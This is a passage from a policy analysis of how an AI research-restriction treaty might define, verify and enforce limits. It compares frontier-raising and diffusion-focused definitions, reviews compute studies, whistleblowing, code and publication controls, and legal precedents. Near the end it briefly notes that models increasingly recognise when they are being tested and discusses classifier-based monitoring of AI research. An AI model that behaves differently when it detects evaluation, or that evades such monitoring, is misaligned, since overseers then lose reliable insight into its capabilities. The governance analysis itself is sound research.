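That is slow for training a model from scratch but fast enough for distillation. The same four chips process 3,400 tokens a second with a 32-billion-parameter model. Training DeepSeek's distilled model of that size took about 8 billion tokens in total. A hobbyist could repeat that training in about 27 days if the software handled long answers equally fast.

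Memory is often a tighter limit than speed. *MegaTrain* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) keeps most of the model in the computer's ordinary memory and sends it to the chip one layer at a time. This allows a single H200, a data-centre chip, to train a model with up to 120 billion parameters. At 40% of its top speed, that chip would need about 80 years to reach the cap, so the method is useful mainly for adapting existing models.

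Neither system makes a better model possible at the cap or reduces the FLOP needed for a given capability. Both reduce the equipment needed, so they are diffusing if an assessor counts equipment. How much they reduce it depends on the baseline. Yuan and colleagues' system trains a 14-billion-parameter model 1.84 times as fast as an earlier program that also uses ordinary memory.

### A narrow medical application

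*Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) tested how well language models find information in patient records. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B was 95.3% accurate. A 4-bit version was 92.1% accurate and needed 54 gigabytes of memory instead of 148. These results are useful to a hospital, but they don't improve the best general model or make such a model cheaper to train.

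The study also shows why a classification needs more than one measurement. An 8-bit version of the same model was only 65.1% accurate, though it should have lost less quality than the 4-bit version. The quantization method evidently mattered as much as the number of bits.

Research on medical imaging would normally pass both tests as well. The MIRI draft permits application-specific work only if it does not advance general capabilities. This condition matters because work with a narrow purpose can produce a general method. "Attention Is All You Need," the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, presented it as a system for machine translation.

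The table places the six cases and distillation according to both tests.

| | Diffusing | Not diffusing |
|---|---|---|
| **Frontier-raising** | The transformer; reinforcement learning for reasoning (probably diffusing) | More reliable training on huge clusters, if there is no cap |
| **Not frontier-raising** | Training over the internet; training on consumer hardware; 4-bit training (borderline); most distillation from one teacher | Quantizing finished models; searching patient records |

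### Three ways to combine the tests

Research in the top left and bottom right of the table is easy to classify because both definitions agree. For the rest, the parties need a rule. They could prohibit research that meets either test, or prohibit frontier-raising research and only monitor diffusing research. They could also prohibit frontier-raising research and apply the diffusion test only to capabilities above a stated danger level, for example those on a list that includes designing pathogens.

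| Project | Prohibit if it meets either test | Prohibit frontier-raising, monitor diffusing | Diffusion test only above a danger level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better distillation from one teacher | Prohibited | Controlled | Prohibited only if it makes a listed capability cheaper |
| Training on gaming chips | Prohibited | Controlled | Prohibited only if it makes a listed capability cheaper |
| Better reinforcement learning for reasoning | Prohibited | Prohibited | Prohibited |

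All three rules stop the reinforcement learning project, assuming that its gain is large enough. They differ on the two diffusing projects.

Prohibiting research that meets either test leaves the fewest gaps, and developers gain nothing by arguing that their work belongs under the other test. It also stops the largest amount of harmless work. A company could not, for example, look for a much cheaper way to distil a customer-service model. *LLMQ* gives privacy as one reason to train on one's own machines, since the alternative is uploading the training data to another company. A hospital with confidential records would lose the option of training locally if nobody could develop the software.

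Monitoring the diffusing research lets both projects continue, but it creates a lot of paperwork for university groups. This suits a drafter who mainly fears an uncontrollable system. It does much less about misuse, because the MIRI draft's ban on sharing covers only prohibited research. Scientists could publish a controlled method once reviewers had seen it, so governments would be warned but publication would not be delayed. The technical body would need the power to hold back a paper or move the work to the prohibited tier.

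A rule based on a danger level exempts the customer-service model and the hospital as long as assessors consider only what a project is meant to do. If they count every foreseeable use, as one reading of Illustration B would require, the rule becomes almost as broad as the first one. If they count only demonstrated uses, the rule can exempt a project even though someone else can apply its published method to a listed capability.

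Forethought's plan to limit only the most dangerous capabilities is narrower still, since it applies only to training above a compute threshold. That threshold wouldn't work here, because distillation and training on gaming chips use too little compute to reach it. Forethought accepts that nobody can define the dangerous capabilities precisely, and compares this to financial fraud, which is illegal even though the law can't list every form of it. The comparison is more convincing for a few large, closely supervised companies than for thousands of small groups that need to know in advance what they may do.

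A drafter who fears both dangers could combine the second and third rules. The agreement would prohibit research that raises the frontier or demonstrably makes a listed capability cheaper, and monitor other diffusing research. The university group's distillation project would be controlled, but would become prohibited if the group tested its method on a listed capability and the cost fell by half. Someone could still misuse the published method, but reviewers would have a chance to see the problem first.

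### Why classifications expire

Once a leading company has built a model with a new capability, research on that capability affects diffusion rather than the frontier. Restricting that research achieves little after an open-weight model has the same capability.

The assessment of research on reasoning models would have changed within a few months. In the summer of 2024, an assessor would have treated research on training such models as a frontier question. OpenAI released a preview of its first reasoning model, o1, that September, and by the end of the year much the same research would also have raised a diffusion question. In January 2025, DeepSeek published R1, a model with similar abilities that anyone could download.

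Permitted methods also improve. If they improved threefold a year, they would take less than eight months to catch up with a prohibited method that had a twofold lead. At tenfold a year, they would take less than four. After that, the prohibition would no longer limit progress. Each classification should therefore expire after a set period, perhaps six months, and assessors should review it sooner if a company releases a model with a listed capability.

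Even carefully written technical definitions go out of date. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes adding a memory limit to the institute's definition of a monitored cluster after a review of research on distributed training.

The MIRI draft's emergency power lets the head of the technical body change the boundaries of restricted research for thirty days without the Executive Council's approval. The same power covers the compute thresholds and the size of monitored clusters.

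Thirty days is long enough for a serious test, since the technical body could complete a run of 10²³ FLOP in about three days with 1,000 H100s at 40% of top speed. The emergency power would work best on a method that a company had shown only to inspectors, and would do little about one already published. If the council let the change lapse, researchers could the next day publish a method it had restricted.

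Most reclassification is routine, however, and the draft by Scher and colleagues does not clearly provide for it. Article VIII, on research, allows the technical body to change the categories through the process in Article III. But Article III lists the articles for which the body can propose ordinary changes, and Article VIII is not on the list. Read literally, the draft lets the technical body tighten restrictions in an emergency but gives it no clear way to relax one that is no longer needed.

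## Checking compliance under each definition

Once assessors have placed a kind of research in a tier, inspectors need ways to find out whether anyone is doing it unlawfully. Scher lists 28 possible methods but takes no position on which research an agreement should restrict. The choice of which research to restrict affects how well nearly all of these methods would work, because it determines how many people inspectors must watch and what a violation looks like.

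### Whom inspectors would watch

Under a frontier-raising definition, inspectors can concentrate on people who might improve the best models. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. They counted 2,708 names in six companies' publications about their models, then raised the total to allow for companies that publish too little detail, such as Anthropic and xAI. Their wider estimate, mentioned earlier, is still only tens of thousands. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett describes an advantage of such a small group: a government might struggle to recruit top researchers into a secret programme without anyone noticing.

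Many more people could do research that a diffusion-focused definition restricts. Scher and colleagues estimate that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences and that between a few million and tens of millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. Inspectors couldn't rule these people out by employer alone, even though most of them would never break the rules.

The number of mistakes also grows with the size of the group. Suppose a screening method wrongly flags 1% of innocent people (an invented figure). It would wrongly flag about 50 of the 5,000 company staff, 700 of the conference attendees, and 100,000 people in a population of ten million. Each of them might then have to be interviewed or hand over records.

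The MIRI draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country. These are short-notice visits to suspected sites, and the United States and China must both agree to each one. Twenty visits would probably cover a country's leading AI companies, but not its university laboratories and small firms.

Scher considers three kinds of violator: secret state projects, established companies, and academics or other researchers with few resources. Scher expects the academics and small groups to make progress slowly or through an entirely new approach, if at all. That is reassuring if the aim is to hold back the frontier, but under a diffusion-focused definition, a small group violates the agreement as soon as it finds a much cheaper way to train an old kind of model.

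Most people would presumably obey the law. Scher guesses that criminalising frontier AI research would cut total effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though this depends on credible enforcement. The deterrent may be weaker for a graduate student who sees no harm in making a small model cheaper to train.

Governments could also offer researchers other work. Scher and colleagues cite the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep Soviet nuclear scientists employed on peaceful projects. A similar programme for several thousand AI researchers seems affordable, but one for everyone who could work on distillation does not.

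### How much compute new methods need

Inspectors are more likely to notice research that needs a lot of hardware. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025), the study of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 mentioned at the start, provides the best evidence on how much it needs. Barnett listed 36 pre-training innovations used in these two models or the earlier models they were based on. For each innovation, he added up the compute for every model trained for the original paper and noted the hardware used. The researchers who introduced the transformer, for example, used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight chips, which together had less than a tenth of the capacity of one H100.

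Barnett could find the hardware for only 23 of the 36 innovations, which makes the finding that about half needed fewer than eight H100s less certain. Of those 23, 13 were below the limit. A limit of about 10²¹ FLOP on total compute, roughly what OpenAI used to train GPT-2, would also have allowed half of the innovations (18 of 36).

Nine of these 18 took almost no compute because they were mostly faster ways of doing the same calculations, which researchers can check without training a whole model. Some still needed a lot of hardware. Work on one method for dividing training among chips used the equivalent of about 485 H100s.

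For several reasons, the study may understate the compute behind an innovation. Barnett counts only published experiments, so failed attempts are missing. He also leaves out most later work confirming that a method still helps in larger models. The study covers neither post-training nor the unpublished methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. However, the published experiments may have been larger than necessary, since researchers with less compute would probably have used it more carefully.

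Total compute also rose about 2.5-fold a year among innovations that took a meaningful amount. Seven of the eight innovations from 2024 took at least 6.6 × 10²² FLOP, more than six times the MIRI draft's monitoring threshold. These totals combine all the training runs in a paper, but the draft applies its threshold to each run separately, so some of the work might still have escaped review.

This trend helps inspectors more under a frontier-raising definition. Some methods bring different benefits at different scales, so a developer who wants to improve the best permitted model eventually has to test a method in large runs. Those runs need clusters that inspectors already monitor. Companies also produced 29 of the 36 innovations, so inspectors who watched only companies would have been watching the organizations that produced most of them.

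A method for training models with little compute only has to work in small runs, so its developers may never need a large cluster. Distilling one of DeepSeek's student models, for instance, took less compute than the monitoring threshold. Scher knows of no technique that could reliably find every cluster of around eight H100s in the world. Under a diffusion-focused definition, inspectors would therefore have to rely more on people and publications than on chips.

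### Reports, code and training records

Scher considers whistleblowing one of the most useful ways to discover secret projects. An agreement could offer whistleblowers anonymity, money and asylum for their families. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already pays people who report financial wrongdoing 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010.

Whistleblowing works best when many people know about a project. If each participant independently has a 1% chance of reporting it (another invented figure), the chance of at least one report is 87% for a project with 200 people and 3% for a project with three. This favours the frontier-raising definition, since projects to build the best models usually involve large teams, while a distillation project may involve only a professor and two students.

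An AI system could review all research and production code at organisations that have declared themselves to inspectors, and report only possible violations. This would keep most trade secrets from human inspectors. Scher sees two main difficulties. Inspectors have to be sure that all relevant code goes through the review, and the reviewing system has to be competent and hard to trick.

Code review would help check compliance under either definition, but it is easier to organise for a few companies than for thousands of laboratories. Reviewers can easily identify distillation, where code trains one model on another's answers, but they would need experiments to tell whether a new way of choosing those answers halves the compute needed.

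Inspectors could also check large training runs for unfamiliar techniques, much as they would with the whitelist in the MIRI draft. Someone who discovered a method in secret would then have trouble using it in a large run. Scher regards this as especially valuable. Such checks suit the frontier-raising definition because the best permitted models need large runs, but they do little about a student model that someone can train on a small cluster.

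Reviewing training data is more useful under a diffusion-focused definition. A treaty could limit how much model-generated text developers use, which models may produce it, or which subjects it covers. Inspectors could then look for a teacher model's answers in a student model's training data. They would first need proof that the developer had trained the model on the data it submitted, and Scher thinks existing techniques for this need more research.

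Data review is also weak under a research restriction because finding a teacher model's answers in the data proves that someone used distillation, but not that anyone did research on it. Inspectors would still need the code and the results of earlier experiments to determine whether anyone had. Under a frontier-raising definition, they could limit these checks to cases where a powerful old teacher might help a new model exceed the permitted frontier.

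### Unexplained gains in capability

Inspectors can also test finished models. If an agreement has stopped both larger training runs and research on better methods, new models should stop improving. A model that does much better than its compute and declared methods can explain is a sign that somebody has broken the rules.

Suppose that models trained with permitted methods and 10²⁴ FLOP score about 60 on a broad test, and a company presents a new model that scores 75. (The scores are invented.) The result gives inspectors a reason to examine the company's code, data and compute records, even if they don't yet know what the company did.

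Suppose a small company presents a student model that scores 55 on a capability test, while an older model that anyone can use scores 60. The company may have trained the student with a tenth of the compute that known methods require, which could seriously violate a diffusion-focused rule, but the test cannot show how much compute the company used.

Inspectors would have to compare the score with a reliable record of the compute the company used. The MIRI draft does not require developers to report runs below 10²² FLOP, so that record might not exist. Even if it did, the company might have a lawful explanation for the score, such as starting from an open-weight model that already did well on the test.

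Testing has limits under a frontier-raising definition too. Scher notes that researchers still cannot predict well how training changes will affect a model's capabilities, and that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. A score of 75 might also come from better prompting or more computation per answer, neither of which requires a new training method. Scher therefore treats an unexplained gain as grounds for further investigation rather than proof. Inspectors also need access to the model, so testing cannot expose a completely secret project.

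### Controlling publication

Scher's catalogue also includes limiting the spread of algorithms and data. Companies would protect their unpublished methods and valuable training material, such as reinforcement learning environments. This is not verification in the usual sense. It would delay secret projects at first, but it would not assure governments that those projects had made no progress of their own.

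Such limits are close to the aim of a diffusion-focused agreement. Publication is one of the main ways a cheaper method reaches other developers, so reviewers would want to see papers before they appear. Scher suggests that software could do much of this reading to reduce delays, and that researchers could register their plans before starting. The university group that wants a better way to choose a teacher's answers might then need approval twice, once for the project and once for the paper. Scher also warns that the later effects of research are inherently difficult to predict, so reviewers would sometimes hold back harmless work.

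*Security Classification of Information*, a history by Arvin Quist, describes how American physicists voluntarily withheld work on nuclear fission once they realised that an atomic bomb was possible. One of the unpublished results was that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists rejected graphite because of faulty measurements and turned to heavy water, but they could never get enough of it. Keeping the American result secret may therefore have made a real difference, partly because the Germans had made this mistake.

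The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made nuclear secrecy compulsory in the United States. Under the "born secret" rule, information about designing nuclear weapons is restricted from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out independently. Scher and colleagues propose that the treaty's research division play a role similar to that of the US agency that decides exactly what counts as a nuclear secret.

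Even this law did not make clear whether it covered publishing. The law made it a crime to "communicate, transmit, or disclose" restricted data with reason to believe that this would harm the United States or help a foreign country. In March 1979, James Goodale explained in the New York Law Journal that the government's case against a magazine depended partly on whether "communicate" included "publish". The MIRI draft avoids this doubt by naming publishing and teaching among the ways people may not share prohibited research.

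The magazine, *The Progressive*, planned to print an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Judge Warren (1979), in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, temporarily barred publication at the government's request, and an injunction followed. But other publications printed the information, the government gave up, and the article appeared that November, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc*. A diffusion-focused rule would often face the same problem, because many useful distillation methods are already public and a new one may be only a small step beyond them.

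A born-secret rule for AI would also be harder for honest researchers to follow, because the inventor of a general training method may not know what others will use it for, whereas a physicist can usually tell whether a calculation concerns a bomb. A narrower precedent is the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which lets US agencies order a particular patent applicant not to disclose an invention. Under a similar rule, researchers could publish unless told not to, but reviewers would have to notice a dangerous paper before it was published.

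### The free-speech objection

In the United States, controls on publication could conflict with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Mark and Scher (2025) argue in *Governing AI R&D* that a system for classifying AI research would be a "classic prior restraint", meaning that the government prevents publication rather than punishing it afterwards. American courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional. To justify one, the government would have to show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. A treaty would not remove the problem, because the Constitution takes precedence over treaties in American law.

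The closest cases concern encryption. In the 1990s, the US government required a licence to export encryption software, and treated putting the code on the internet as exporting it. Daniel Bernstein challenged the rules because he wanted to share an encryption program he had written as an academic project. In May 1999, Judge Fletcher wrote for an appeals court panel that the rules burdened scientific expression, gave officials unlimited discretion and lacked adequate safeguards. That September, the court decided to hear the case again, and Chief Judge Hug (1999) issued an order in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* withdrawing the panel's opinion, so the opinion does not bind other courts.

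Peter Junger, a law professor, brought a similar case because he wanted to post encryption code on a course website. Officials had told him that he could freely export a printed book chapter containing the code but might need a licence for the electronic version. In *Junger v. Daley*, Chief Judge Martin (2000) held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. He also accepted that national security can outweigh this protection if the government shows that the harms are "real, not merely conjectural". The court sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules were lawful.

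These cases leave a frontier-raising rule in a somewhat better position than a diffusion-focused one. Governments could enforce much of it by limiting what companies do with large clusters, and many of those companies already keep their best methods secret. A diffusion-focused rule depends more on stopping academics from publishing, and Mark and Scher think academic research has the strongest claim to protection. They expect courts to protect model weights, which are instructions for a machine, less than algorithms that people write and discuss. A limit on releasing dangerous open-weight models might therefore survive a legal challenge that would defeat a limit on distillation papers.

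The position is partly reversed on the question of harm. Mark and Scher suspect that some courts would find the danger of an uncontrollable AI too abstract, and they think courts would more readily accept the danger that AI could help people make biological weapons. Their comparison concerns restrictions on releasing models, where the government has less to prove. With a research paper, the government would still have to explain why a training method on its own would lead directly to an attack, and for most distillation research it probably couldn't.

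Some other countries have very few protections for speech. Scher warns that governments could misuse verification for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. The risk is greater under a diffusion-focused definition, because it gives officials a reason to inspect many more universities and private computers. Clear rules, quick decisions and a right of appeal would reduce the harm but would require a large staff.

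### When AI systems do the research

All these estimates assume that people do most of the research, which may no longer be true by the time an agreement takes effect. If AI systems do it instead, a restricted project would still need compute but might not need rare experts. Interviews, employment records and whistleblowers would then be less useful, and Barnett thinks restrictions aimed at human researchers would be far less effective.

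Under a frontier-raising definition, inspectors would lose the advantage of having only a few thousand people to watch. They could still review large training runs, because an AI system doing research would also have to test whether its ideas work at scale. It is unclear how much this would slow automated research, and Scher notes that earlier studies disagree. Small experiments would be harder to oversee under either definition, but the diffusion-focused definition restricts more of them.

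Automation also makes it possible to detect some restricted research by monitoring how customers use AI models. AI companies already use software called classifiers to flag requests for help with biological weapons, and Scher suggests that they could easily extend these to restricted AI research. If small laboratories relied on a few companies' models to design and run experiments, inspectors could detect some diffusing research without visiting the laboratories. It would be much harder to prove to a rival government that the classifiers covered all the relevant chips.

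Scher argues that monitoring an AI system also raises fewer moral and legal objections than monitoring a person. But the classifiers would scan what people ask the system as well as what it does, including questions from millions of customers with no connection to restricted research. Scher proposes that automated checks pass only suspicious cases to human reviewers. With so many customers, even a small error rate could expose many innocent people's work to those reviewers.

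A government could instead try to prevent AI systems from becoming good enough at research to need this oversight. For example, Scher suggests that an agreement could limit computer code to 5% of a model's training data and require the model to score below a set level on tests of AI research. Such tests cannot prove that a model lacks an ability, since someone may later find a better way to bring it out. The agreement's start date also matters. Barnett warns that if developers release a model that can automate AI research and run on a cluster too small for inspectors to monitor, stopping people from using it could become effectively impossible.
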